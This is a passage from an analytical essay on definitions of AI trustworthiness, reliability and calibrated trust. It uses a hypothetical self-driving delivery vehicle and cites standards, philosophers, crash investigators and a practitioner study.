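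Selection can be harder to spot when the evidence looks technical. If a vehicle's true braking rate is 98% and its makers run ten batches of 100 encounters, they can expect about four batches to show 99% or better by chance. They could publish only one of those, and every number in the assurance case would be correct. Readers who inspected the argument would not see the batches that the makers left out.

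This vehicle would still not be trustworthy under the ISO/IEC definition, which requires both an ability and a way to verify it, because the vehicle lacks the ability. The objection is a bigger problem for grades and certificates, because assessors have to award them on the evidence they receive. The best remedy is to register tests before running them and report every result. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that independent evaluation matters most when developers choose the scenarios or interpret ambiguous results. However, an independent evaluator who sees only the published batch has no more evidence than anyone else.

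### Stakeholders who expect different things

Tate lists the parties whose trust would matter for a self-driving car: federal, state and local governments, passengers, other road users, insurers, consumer groups and the companies involved. They differ in what they value, how much risk they accept and how much technical evidence they can follow.

His answer is to write different arguments for different audiences. A regulator may need test results and proof of legal compliance, while a buyer also wants to know whether the vehicle is worth its price. This works well when people want different information about the same behaviour, but less well when they want different behaviour. Suppose residents expect the delivery vehicle to brake in 99.5% of encounters, the courier company expects no more than one needless stop per 1,000 km, and no setting achieves both. Evidence can show each group whether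 the vehicle meets its expectation, but cannot resolve the conflict. If "stakeholders' expectations" means everybody's, the vehicle is untrustworthy at every setting. If it means each group's own, the vehicle can be trustworthy to one group and not the other, so anyone who calls it trustworthy has to specify to whom.

Expectations can also be too low. If residents are used to poor braking, a mediocre vehicle can be shown to meet their expectations. Tate's own definition partly avoids this problem because it rules out undesirable behaviour whether or not anyone expects it, but someone still has to decide what counts as undesirable.

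### When the records lapse

Suppose the vehicle's test certificate expires at midnight on 30 September. On 1 October the vehicle drives the same streets with the same software and brakes as well as it did the day before. If losing valid evidence lowers trustworthiness, the vehicle has become less trustworthy overnight, even though it poses the same risk to a pedestrian.

Supporters of graded levels can reply that the level was never a property of the vehicle alone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes it as the currently justified strength of a claim, which can change while the vehicle stays the same. This is a good defence of the levels, but supporters who make it largely concede Tate's point, because only the assurance lapsed at midnight. The weaker reading of the ISO/IEC definition also holds, because a vehicle without a current certificate is still verifiable if somebody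 can test it again.

Expiry dates still make sense, because cameras get knocked, drivers change their habits and streets change, so with each month it is more likely that some assumption behind the old evidence has failed. But a date is a crude substitute for checking, since it can withdraw approval from a vehicle that still works or leave approval in place for months after a camera is knocked in the depot. Tying the evidence to its assumptions, as Zheng and colleagues propose, would be more accurate, provided that someone notices when an assumption fails. Nobody noticed in the vehicle with the tilted camera, and a valid certificate would only have given its driver another reason to look down at her delivery list.

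## Trustworthiness as deserving trust, beyond reliability

A valid certificate can show that a vehicle brakes well, but many philosophers think even a perfect record is not enough to deserve trust. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the sanctions last, yet it would be odd to call him trustworthy.

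### Trust and mere reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier gave the distinction between trust and reliance its best-known form in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). People can rely on someone's habits, fears or self-interest, but to trust someone is to depend on their good will. After somebody has poisoned food in a shop, customers who may still have to buy there no longer trust their fellow shoppers, but they can rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

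Trust differs from mere reliance when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trust, by contrast, can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* complains that most of the literature discusses only betrayal and disappointment and ignores being let down. Ignoring it makes the line between people and machines look sharper, because drivers do say a car let them down, though few would say it betrayed them.

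The best practical reason to care about motives is that a record covers only situations that have already come up. Suppose two manufacturers sell vehicles that brake in 99.2% of encounters. One repairs faults because it doesn't want anyone to get hurt, and the other because a regulator reads its logs. If the regulator loses its funding, or a fault appears that no rule covers, the second manufacturer has no reason to act. Baier notes that people who trust others with something they value usually give them some discretion over how to look after it, and nobody can write rules in advance for everything that discretion covers.

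An engineer could reply that motives are then just evidence about reliability in a wider range of conditions, which accounts for much of the argument but not all of it. Even if the sanctions on the sexist employer never lapsed and he never mistreated anyone, his staff could still say that he didn't deserve their trust. They want him to care about them, and they can't tell whether he does by predicting his behaviour.

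Good will is a disputed criterion, though. Baier herself describes a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better. He means well, but he has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* also reports the objection that people often trust strangers without presuming any good will. Some philosophers therefore look for a moral commitment instead. Most agree that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", but they disagree about what that factor is.

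The encyclopedia also notes that, perhaps beyond some threshold, the more one person monitors another, the less they trust them. This is in tension with the ISO/IEC definition, which requires a trustworthy system to meet expectations verifiably. A town that checks every braking log against street video has strong evidence about the vehicle and little need to trust its manufacturer.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

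Organisational psychologists have a more detailed model of why people trust each other. It comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. As Liebherr and colleagues summarise it, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whom one expects to do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. That willingness depends on how the truster judges three qualities:

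- Ability is the competence to do the task.
- Benevolence is good intentions towards the truster that go beyond self-interest.
- Integrity is moral and just conduct, including honesty and consistency.

Trust also depends on the truster's general tendency to trust, especially before the two parties have dealt with each other. The perceived level of risk then affects whether the truster acts on that trust.

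The model explains why a courier might hand his keys to one mechanic and not to another. By itself it doesn't establish which mechanic deserves them, because it relies on the courier's perception of each mechanic's ability, kindness and honesty, and a fraud who seemed to have all three would win his trust too.

Machines fit the model only in part. A braking function can have ability, but it has no intentions towards anyone. Lee and See adapted the scheme to automation in 2004, and later writers describe their categories differently. According to Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues, in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, the categories are performance, process and purpose. Liebherr and colleagues give them as performance, predictability and intent:

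| Quality in a person | Counterpart in automation | What a driver might ask about the braking function |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | How often does it brake for a pedestrian? |
| Integrity | Process, or predictability | How does it decide, and does it behave consistently? |
| Benevolence | Purpose, or intent | What did its makers build it to do, and for whose benefit? |

The difference in wording matters for learned components. A pedestrian detector's behaviour may be easy to predict after enough drives, even if nobody understands the process by which it reaches its answers.

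The benevolence row is about the machine's makers. Liebherr and colleagues list a widely used 19-item questionnaire on trust in automation that includes a scale called "Intention of Developers". A driver who fills it in judges both the function's competence and its makers' motives, so a single trust score combines opinions about two different parties.

### The case against trustworthy machines

Ryan concludes that people can only *rely* on AI. He considers narrow AI, which does specific tasks, and leaves aside hypothetical machines with human-like general abilities. His argument runs roughly as follows:

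1. People can properly trust something only if it could betray them, which requires it to be capable of good will towards them or of moral responsibility for a commitment.
2. AI feels nothing, so it has no good will, and it cannot bear moral responsibility for what it does.
3. Therefore, people cannot properly trust AI.
4. Only something that people can properly trust can be trustworthy.
5. Therefore, AI cannot be trustworthy, however reliable it is.

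Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in AI, believe in its competence and make themselves vulnerable to it. What he calls the rational account counts this as trust, because it defines trust as just a prediction that someone will do as expected. Ryan objects that this account describes reliance, and that it would also imply that the sexist employer's staff can trust their employer.

He supports the point about betrayal with a story from the philosopher Herman Tavani. A robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light, although its owner needs to get his wife to hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no alternative. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* similarly says that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy.

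The encyclopedia describes how parents sometimes lend a teenager the car without being sure he will behave, because they hope that being trusted will make him more responsible. This supports Ryan's side particularly well, since trusting a frozen pedestrian detector for that reason would be pointless. The detector gives the same output whether or not anyone is relying on it.

Ryan also worries that if people treat a vehicle as a trustworthy agent, its manufacturer may find it easier to blame a crash on the vehicle's decisions. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and reserve trust for the people and organisations that make and use it.

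### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, keep the word "trust" but define it without good will. They use "contract" broadly, for any stated behaviour that a user expects, such as braking for pedestrians in daylight. Their argument amounts to this:

1. To trust something is to believe that it can keep a particular contract, and to accept vulnerability to what it does.
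2. People can take this attitude towards an AI model.
3. Therefore, people can trust AI.
4. Something is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
5. Some AI models are capable of keeping some contracts.
6. Therefore, some AI models are trustworthy with respect to some contracts.

Jacovi and colleagues reject Ryan's first premise, because their account doesn't require the trusted party to have good will or moral responsibility. Ryan would reject their definitions of trust and trustworthiness, in premises 1 and 4, because he thinks they describe reliance and reliability. The two sides don't appear to disagree about the facts, since Ryan can accept that a model keeps a contract, and Jacovi and colleagues don't claim that it cares about anyone. Testing the delivery vehicle therefore couldn't settle the dispute.

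The contract view makes claims more precise. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall but is more accurate for some groups of applicants. A loan officer who knows the pattern can judge when to rely on it. Similarly, a driver who knows that the vehicle brakes in 99.6% of daylight encounters and about 92% of those at dusk can rely on the function by day and take more care at dusk. The driver could not make this adjustment from the overall rate alone. Contracts can also cover more than accuracy, and Jacovi and colleagues suggest drawing them from the EU expert group's requirements.

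Their definition of AI creates a difficulty, however, because it covers only automation to which the user attributes intent, and they say that trust in other automation can count as mere reliance. A driver who thinks of the braking function as a colleague would then trust it, while one who thinks of it as a gadget would only rely on it, even if both used it in the same way. Ryan would say that the first driver is mistaken about what the function is.

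The word "contract" is also a little misleading, because the vehicle hasn't agreed to anything. Jacovi and colleagues chose it partly because it implies an obligation on the *developer*, so their view of who should answer for a failure is close to Ryan's.

Ryan's proposed vocabulary has its own drawback, because "reliable" is only one entry on NIST's lists. Engineers need a word for the whole set of qualities, and "trustworthy" works if they say what they mean by it. But Ryan is right that the word suggests more than engineers can show about a machine, especially in an advertisement.

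### Putting the observer into the definition

Bisconti and colleagues instead make trustworthiness partly a matter of perception. They rewrite an ISO/IEC definition so that trustworthiness is an attribute that results from meeting stakeholders' expectations, and they drop the requirement that meeting those expectations be verifiable.

Their main example is a robot that pours water into a glass. An observer expects pouring to look a certain way, based on the robot's appearance, earlier encounters with it and how people usually pour. If the robot's arm jerks, he doubts that it will succeed, even though it may never spill any water.

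Their formula starts with intrinsic trustworthiness, Tᵢ, which is the share of the qualities needed for the task that the system actually has:

Tᵢ = Q / Q_total

Perceived trustworthiness, Tₚ, compares the behaviour that the observer sees, B, with the behaviour he expects, φ:

Tₚ = (B / φ) · u, where u = exp(−γ |B − φ|)

The expectation φ depends on how transparent the system seems, whether its decision rules seem to come from people or from the machine itself, and whether a human oversees it. The observer's personality and general tendency to trust also affect it. Bisconti and colleagues call *u* perceived uncertainty, but it is highest when behaviour matches expectations, so it works more like confidence. The constant γ sets how quickly confidence falls as the mismatch grows. Overall trustworthiness is then

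T = 1 / (1 + |Tᵢ − Tₚ|)

Suppose the braking function has nine of the ten qualities it needs, so Tᵢ is 0.9. Passengers expected behaviour worth 10 points but rate it 8 because it stops with a jolt. With γ at 0.1, *u* is about 0.82 and Tₚ is about 0.66. The gap between the intrinsic and perceived values is about 0.24, and T is 0.80.

If engineers add the missing quality and the passengers don't notice, Tᵢ rises to 1, the gap widens and T falls to 0.74. A dangerous vehicle with only two of the ten qualities would score a perfect 1 if everyone recognised how bad it was, because Tᵢ and Tₚ would both be 0.2. The formula measures calibration, or how well perception matches reality, rather than whether the system deserves trust.

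Bisconti and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula covers only one observer at one moment and depends on a list of needed qualities that nobody has agreed on. They plan experiments to test whether transparency, human-made rules and oversight reduce uncertainty as they expect. Until then, engineers would learn more from Tᵢ and Tₚ separately than from T. When a knock tilts the camera, Tᵢ drops while Tₚ stays the same, and the widening gap is a warning that people now trust the vehicle too much.

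### Measuring calibrated trust

People will use machines whether or not the machines deserve trust, so it matters whether people's trust is calibrated. Liebherr and colleagues call trust in a system calibrated only when it is calibrated for every user in every scenario, which is a high standard.

They describe three ways to measure it. To see how these differ, imagine a test-track experiment in which researchers can secretly change how often the vehicle brakes for a dummy pedestrian, and drivers rate their trust from 0 to 100. The figures are invented.

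One method compares trust ratings between groups that use systems of different reliability. For example, one group drives a vehicle that brakes for pedestrians 99% of the time and gives it an average rating of 85, while another drives one that brakes 80% of the time and gives it 70. The less reliable vehicle gets the lower rating, as it should, but 70 may still be far too high for a vehicle that misses one pedestrian in five. Liebherr and colleagues note this weakness and say the method is the most common because it is easy to build into a study.

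The same drivers start with a braking rate of 99%, which drops to 80% and then returns to 99%. Their average trust rating falls from 85 to 55 and then rises to 70. Trust sensitivity, the change in trust divided by the change in reliability, is about 1.6 rating points per percentage point during the decline (30/19) and 0.8 during the recovery (15/19). Liebherr and colleagues cite real studies in which trust fell more when reliability declined than it rose after a comparable improvement. People who respond this way would continue to distrust a vehicle for some time after a complete repair.

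One method compares drivers' behaviour with an ideal. Researchers might decide that anyone driving the 80% version should keep a foot over the brake near a crossing. Drivers who do so on only 60% of approaches fall short on the other 40%, whatever they write on a questionnaire. This method comes closest to measuring what matters for a pedestrian, but somebody has to define the ideal, and people may disagree about it.

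Questionnaires work best before and after use, because answering them while driving would distract the driver. Eye tracking works during use and could have detected the driver's glance at her delivery list, although a glance away might also mean that she was bored or late.

Jacovi and colleagues propose a test of whether users' trust in a model is *warranted*. Researchers measure trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. Trust is warranted if it changes because the model's trustworthiness changed. A user who trusts a model because of its polished interface will trust it just as much when its predictions get worse. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy.

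Trust can be calibrated without being warranted, though they treat the two as much the same. Suppose a driver trusts a vehicle because he likes the dashboard, and the vehicle happens to be excellent. His trust is calibrated because it matches the vehicle's trustworthiness, but only by luck. For a system that may change, warranted trust is more valuable because it can adjust when the system does.

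Even when trust is warranted, people need evidence to adjust it as a system changes. The delivery vehicle braked in 99.2% of encounters in summer and 97.8% in autumn. If a driver has 40 encounters in a season and each has the same independent chance of a miss, the probability of seeing no misses is about 73% in summer and 41% in autumn (0.992⁴⁰ and 0.978⁴⁰). Roughly two drivers in five would get through the autumn without any sign that the function had become less reliable. Those drivers can't calibrate their trust from experience, so they depend on the manufacturer to tell them.

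### A changed device and a promise to repair it

Suppose the manufacturer has promised to track braking rates, inspect the cameras every month and warn drivers of any problem. In October it notices the decline, tells drivers not to rely on the function at dusk and starts retraining the detector. The vehicle has not met its 99% requirement, but the manufacturer has kept its promise and may deserve as much trust as before. Ryan's view fits this case well because it distinguishes the vehicle's reliability from the manufacturer's trustworthiness. He accepts that people can trust an organisation, although philosophers disagree about whether this means trusting the organisation itself or the people in it.

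Conversely, if the manufacturer saw the poor dusk figures in August and kept quiet, drivers who later found out could reasonably feel betrayed, even though the vehicle met its overall requirement that month.

Ability, benevolence and integrity apply much more naturally to the manufacturer than to the vehicle. A manufacturer with benevolence and integrity will probably try to keep the promise. Its ability to do so is harder to judge when the faulty part is a learned component, since even a sincere manufacturer might not know how to fix it. The manufacturer might also go out of business while its vehicles are still on the road.

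Jacovi and colleagues' idea of explicit contracts can be applied to both the vehicle and its manufacturer. The vehicle's contract is to brake in 99% of encounters, and the manufacturer's is to find and report any shortfall within a stated time. Tests provide the evidence for the vehicle's contract, but as Jacovi and colleagues point out, they are valid only if conditions have shifted negligibly since. The manufacturer's contract matters most when conditions have shifted more than that. Finding and reporting a shortfall does not make the vehicle any safer until drivers hear the warning or the repair arrives, and a pedestrian has no say in how long that takes. In autumn the function missed 19 pedestrians at dusk, or about six a month if the misses were evenly spread over three months, so a promise to report problems "promptly" should specify a number of days.

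## Who decides what was intended, and can it be written down?

The vehicle's 99% requirement and its manufacturer's promises all depend on what "pedestrian" means. A woman pushing a bicycle is on foot, but from the side a camera captures mostly the bicycle. A child on a scooter is not on foot, but her parents would still expect the vehicle to avoid her. Most definitions of trustworthiness compare what a system does with what somebody intended, required or expected, so they can't be applied to these cases until somebody decides whose idea of a pedestrian counts. Chance and colleagues want a specification to define trustworthy behaviour before verification and separately from it, but learned components often have no such specification.

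### How a specification becomes implicit

Kroll and Berzins explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022) that engineers can specify ordinary software by stating either the correct output for each input or the rules the program must follow. Verification then compares the program with the specification, and validation checks that the specification captures what stakeholders want. Developers of a learned component instead choose a data set and a training objective, which define its behaviour only indirectly. Kroll and Berzins ask what engineers can verify or validate such a component against when it has no explicit specification.

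Training supplies a substitute. Developers choose a loss function ℓ, which sets a penalty for each wrong output, and adjust the component *f* to make the average penalty small over *n* examples, each an image xᵢ with a label yᵢ:

training loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Then they count how often the component is right on test images it has not seen. The examples, loss function and test score stand in for a statement of what people wanted, and each can differ from it.

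The labels come from people, sometimes on crowd-working platforms, and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) warns that these annotators make mistakes when the task is unclear. If their instructions don't mention scooters, one annotator may mark the child as a pedestrian and the next may not, and the component will learn a mixture of the two that nobody chose. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the main safety standard for car electronics, adds that a training set is necessarily incomplete as a specification. It also describes the trained model as "correct by construction" with respect to that set, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm, so agreement with the training data is not evidence that the data were right.

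A loss function contains a judgement about which errors matter. Let *p* be the probability that the object ahead is a person. Braking has the lower expected penalty when

p > (penalty for a needless stop) / (penalty for a needless stop + penalty for a miss)

With equal penalties, the vehicle should brake only if a person is more likely than not. If the penalty for a miss is 100 times the penalty for a needless stop, it should brake whenever the probability of a person is above about 1%. Developers who accept equal penalties by default have decided how much weight to give a pedestrian's safety, perhaps without noticing. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) observe that developers often specify machine learning by such optimisation measures instead of by requirements based on stakeholders' needs.

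Mistakes in the labels make test scores less accurate. Suppose annotators labeled 20 of 1,000 test images "bicycle" when each showed a person pushing a bicycle. A detector that learned to make the same mistake would be marked correct on all 20, so it could score 99% while being right about only 970 images.

An implicit specification can help with validation. Kroll and Berzins find that data-driven designs make verification harder but some kinds of validation easier, because people can examine the data and how developers gathered them. For example, anyone with access to the images can count the scooters, while an assumption behind a hand-written rule may stay hidden.

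### Defining "pedestrian"

The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the challenges of verification and specification as "tightly linked", because engineers verify a learned component against its requirements. A requirement to brake for pedestrians is hard to verify until someone defines "pedestrian". "Anyone on foot" covers a woman with a bicycle but excludes a child on a scooter and anyone in a wheelchair. Defining a pedestrian by legs, arms, torso and head doesn't help much either, because, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out, those concepts are just as hard to specify in pixels.

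Another option is to define the task by its purpose. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) suggests that perception software should detect all and only the things that affect control decisions. The braking function would then have to stop for anything it would be wrong to hit, whatever its category. This settles the cases of the bicycle and the scooter, but someone still has to decide whether it would be wrong to hit a dog, or a cardboard box that might have a child inside. The paper concedes that this requirement is not mathematically precise, and neither are the training data used in its place.

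In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. US crash investigators at the NTSB reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was about 100 metres away, but never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

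Software that fails to recognise a person isn't doing what anyone could plausibly have intended. But if the design ignores people who cross away from a crosswalk, the intention itself has a gap, and software could follow the design perfectly and still hit someone. A better definition of "pedestrian" might still not have saved the victim, because the design also ruled out emergency braking to lessen a collision and relied on the operator. Investigators named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause.

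Engineers can still write down part of what they want. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* would relax the demand for a complete specification of perception software, but require specifications for the training set and measures of what it covers. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes two tables, one for how the data should be distributed and one for how often the component may confuse one category with another. The vehicle's makers could require that at least 2% of images show someone pushing a bicycle, and that the detector miss no more than one in 200 of those people.

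Interviews suggest that many developers lack even this much. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), six interviewees said that nobody had told them how varied the data should be or when a data set was complete. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports that some learned components are given requirements they cannot meet. A requirement that a detector "avoid failure in all scenarios" puts the intention in writing, but developers cannot use it to decide which failures to fix first.

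### Rules written for people

Driving law puts intentions in writing, but for human readers. Under Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, a driver who has overtaken should return to the left promptly, but without cutting in. Learners spend hours finding out what this means in practice. Abeywickrama and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a 2021 workshop in a UK research programme, count the lack of machine-readable driving rules among the main obstacles to specifying automated vehicles.

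Even a precise rule can depend on unstated assumptions. One example is a warehouse robot that is required never to hit a wall. Software that tries to construct a controller from this requirement reports that none exists, because the requirement doesn't rule out walls that move and hit the robot. Adding the assumption that walls stay put, which a person would never think to mention, solves the problem. Listing everything a human driver takes for granted on a street is much harder.

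Sometimes the only requirement is to match what people do. A system that reads medical scans may be meant to agree with expert radiologists, so its intended behaviour includes their mistakes. Abeywickrama and colleagues also question whether anyone can check the real intent behind some requirements.

Intentions can also conflict. In a crowded market square, a vehicle is safest if it waits until the way is completely clear, but it makes more progress if it creeps forward. The paper lists ten such challenges and proposes research on them. It reports the judgement of experts from several fields and does not test any method, so it is better evidence that the problem is hard than that any particular remedy works.

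### Adding AI to the NIST framework

Bundas, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Framework for Characterizing the Behavior of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical and IoT Systems*, tried to give engineers a place to record such intentions. NIST's 2017 framework had no vocabulary designed for learned components, so they compared three ways to extend it, using a self-driving car that must avoid an object in its path:

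| Approach | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Attach AI requirements to the existing concerns | Keeps a structure that experts have already vetted | Some requirements fit badly; a record of decisions kept for explainability ends up under "human factors" |
| Add new concerns, such as explainability, to the existing trees | Each requirement has a precise place | AI concerns are scattered across several trees |
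| Add a new top-level aspect, "Rationality" | All AI concerns are together | Some overlap with existing concerns, such as timing |

Under the third approach, bias, ethics and fairness belong to Rationality, which is separate from Trustworthiness. A vehicle that braked less reliably for dark-skinned pedestrians could therefore fail on Rationality but pass on Trustworthiness if it still met its safety requirements. The initial proposal also put data privacy under Rationality, although privacy was already under Trustworthiness.

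The requirements themselves pose a larger difficulty. In the example, the training data have the properties "exhaustiveData", which indicates a sufficient sample of scenarios, and "balanced". The car has the property "peerReviewed", which means that someone has checked it for bias. These labels make it easy to see that a concern depends on a judgement, but the logic does not supply that judgement. If nobody thought of scooters, an engineer could tick "exhaustiveData" in good faith and the logic would not detect the omission.

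### Are fairness and privacy part of the intention?

Máté and colleagues have a different way to place fairness and privacy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trustworthiness concerns how a system's behaviour relates to its intended behaviour, and whether people can assess that relation.
2. Privacy, fairness and ethics constrain what the intended behaviour should be.
3. They are therefore not separate parts of trustworthiness, but requirements that a particular context may adopt.
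4. Once a context adopts one, breaking it is a failure to do what was intended, and showing that the system respects it is part of assessability.

This explains why a camera-equipped robot vacuum needs a privacy requirement and a rule-based pump controller may not. It also forces people to define fairness rather than just list it. They might want the vehicle to fail to detect the same share of children as of adults, or the same number of each in a year. If children step out more often than adults, it can do both only by detecting everyone. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that many definitions of fairness conflict in this way, so no system can satisfy them all.

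The argument does not settle who adopts the requirement. Máté and colleagues also accept that their two pillars are "agnostic" about whether the intended behaviour is desirable.

### A harmful intention, faithfully carried out

Imagine that the courier company has its vehicle record everyone who enters a clinic on its route, and sells the list. The specification describes this openly. The vehicle records people accurately, protects the list from thieves, brakes for 99.5% of pedestrians and keeps logs that any auditor can read. The definitions give different verdicts, and their holders have different replies:

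| Definition | Is the vehicle trustworthy? | Reply open to its holders |
|---|---|---|
| Designed behaviour (NIST working group) | Yes | The designers did wrong, and the vehicle did not malfunction |
| What people require and expect, and nothing else (National Research Council) | No, if patients count | Nobody at the clinic expects a delivery vehicle to record them |
| Users' requirements (Liebherr and colleagues) | Yes, if only the company counts as the user | Count patients as users too, and accept that requirements will conflict |
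| Ability and assessability (Máté and colleagues) | Yes, until the context adopts a privacy requirement | Privacy law can supply the requirement |
| A list of characteristics | No, if privacy is on the list | Add an entry when a new kind of harm appears |
| Stakeholders' expectations (ISO/IEC) | To the company, but not to the patients | Always specify to whom |
| Dependably avoids undesirable behaviour (Tate) | No, if the company isn't the judge of what is undesirable | Let a regulator or the public judge |
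| Deserving trust in the fuller sense (Ryan) | The word doesn't apply to a vehicle | The company doesn't deserve trust |

Calling the vehicle trustworthy is less absurd than it sounds, because a definition based on intended behaviour separates faults from deliberate acts, which is useful in court. If a software fault had caused the vehicle to record patients, engineers would need to repair it. Since the recording was intended, the remedy is to stop the company. But the word "trustworthy" gives patients bad advice, because they will read it as a recommendation.

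Nothing in the model's two pillars lowers the score for what the company is doing. Máté and colleagues could reply that their model already accounts for good intentions, since it treats benevolence as beneficial design intent that people assess through transparency. But transparency is excellent in this case, because the documents show exactly what the company is doing.

Their distinction between the system's behaviour and its specification is also less clear than it seems. They include safety under ability and define it as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users or the environment, without mentioning intention. If the company had told the vehicle to brake less often in poor districts, the vehicle could be unsafe while doing exactly what its designers intended. It is hard to see why breaking someone's leg should count against the vehicle regardless of intention, when exposing someone's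 medical visit counts only if someone has adopted a privacy requirement. They might answer that safety matters in nearly every context and privacy only in some. That is a reason to include safety by default, but it doesn't make safety different in kind from privacy.

The argument therefore works best as advice to engineers to turn fairness and privacy into requirements that someone can check. It doesn't show that a system without fairness and privacy can be trustworthy in the sense that matters to the people it affects.

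### What practitioners say a system is supposed to do

In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) asked people who build software what they mean by "trustworthy". Three teams in Sweden, Italy and the United States interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, from fields such as telecommunications, defence, cars, banking and government. The researchers found them through professional networks, through recommendations and by contacting them directly, and chose them for variety and experience rather than as a representative sample. They recorded nearly 20 hours of interviews and grouped the answers into themes. They used language models to help summarise the interviews, but reviewed the summaries and took quotations from the transcripts.

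Bosch and colleagues report remarkable agreement that a trustworthy system consistently does what it is supposed to do, and nothing else. A defence architect, for example, wanted a small change in the input to produce only a small change in the output, and no secret contact with an outside server. This definition is close to the 1999 committee's.

The participants agreed less than the summary suggests. A banker included auditability and traceability, a payments specialist added privacy and legal compliance, and one participant said he didn't trust AI at all and relied on human checks. The common wording also leaves out who decides what a system is supposed to do. A bank and its customers could both accept the wording and still disagree about whether an assistant is supposed to recommend the bank's own products.

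Generative AI, which produces text or program code, fits this definition badly because its output is probabilistic and can vary when the request does not. One participant, who develops software for planning airline crews, described an "8 out of 10 correct" problem: most answers are right, but users can't tell which ones are wrong. Bosch and colleagues identify four strategies for coping, and organisations often combine them:

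| Strategy | Where trust comes from | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Measuring results in use | Feedback on airline crew plans | Slow or silent failures |
| Engineering | Staged tests, quality gates and risk analysis | Splitting an underwater robot's mission into some 250 parts to check | Methods lag behind deployment |
| Statistical | Results within an agreed margin, with monitoring for drift | AI agents that try repeatedly until the result is close enough | Customers struggle to define the margin |
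| Containment | Safeguards around a model that nobody trusts | Masking citizens' personal data before a model sees them | Cost and complexity |

Unlike the others, the statistical strategy changes the intention as well as the way of checking it. The defence architect argued that success could no longer be simply on or off. The delivery vehicle's requirement already works this way. It permits ten misses in 1,000 encounters, and somebody had to decide that ten was acceptable.

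A telecommunications architect said that if the same AI system writes both a program and its tests, "you test what you implemented and not what you should." He wanted separate systems for the two jobs. This helps when a single system would repeat its own misreading of a requirement, but two systems can make the same mistake if they work from the same ambiguous sentence, just as training and test images can share a wrong label.

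The study shows how experienced people describe their work, which is mostly using AI to build software. It did not measure whether organisations that follow any of the four strategies have fewer failures.

### When the intention changes

People can change their minds about a system after it enters use. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a powered mobility device for a disabled child, who needs different help as her skills develop. They add that a loss of public trust might require changing the specification even if the system is perfectly safe.

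Suppose the city decides in January that children on scooters count as pedestrians. The previous summer, the vehicle braked in 992 of 1,000 encounters with people on foot. The video also shows 40 children on scooters, and the vehicle braked for 22 of them. The city's new intention lowers the vehicle's braking rate for that summer from 99.2% to 97.5% (1,014 of 1,040).

Which figure counts depends partly on whether the city has corrected the old intention or replaced it. If the makers always meant to protect children and forgot to mention scooters, the 18 misses were failures in summer too. The 2004 account of dependability would count them as failures because it allows for a specification that is itself wrong. If everyone had knowingly left scooters to a different safety system, the makers delivered what they had agreed. Even then, the new intention should decide whether the vehicle stays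 on the road, because the previous spring's agreement does not protect a child in January. The old intention remains the fair standard for judging the makers' earlier work.

The switch has different effects under different definitions. If designed behaviour is the standard, nothing changes until the designers revise the design. If stakeholders' expectations are the standard, the vehicle may stop being trustworthy as soon as residents hear the news, before its makers can respond. Kroll and Berzins recommend limiting any claim of validation to a period of time, which at least makes clear which intention the claim refers to.

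When data define the intention, the system can alter it. Kroll and Berzins give the example of software that recommends maintenance for an engine. Technicians follow the advice, so the records show that this maintenance precedes successful repairs, and the next version recommends it again. Less frequent maintenance might work equally well, but nobody tries it. Developers who treat those records as a statement of what experts want are partly copying the previous version of their software.

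Changing a requirement does not update the examples that were labelled under the old one. After the city's decision, scooter riders are still labelled "not a pedestrian" in the vehicle's old training and test images. If the makers retrain the detector on corrected labels but keep the old test set, every child on a scooter it newly recognises will count as an error, and it may score lower than the old detector even though it is better.

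## When the system itself changes

If the makers of the delivery vehicle retrain its detector on corrected labels for children on scooters, the summer record is evidence about the old detector. That evidence is still useful, because both detectors were trained on nearly the same images with the same algorithm. But the makers should check whether the conclusions they drew from it hold for the new detector, because retraining can change behaviour in situations that nobody meant to affect.

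### Updates and learning in use

When a model is frozen and its makers replace it from time to time, each version has a fixed set of parameters. Every vehicle running version 4 has the same parameters, so a stop by one vehicle is evidence about the whole fleet. Before releasing version 5, engineers can run both versions on the same recordings and compare them.

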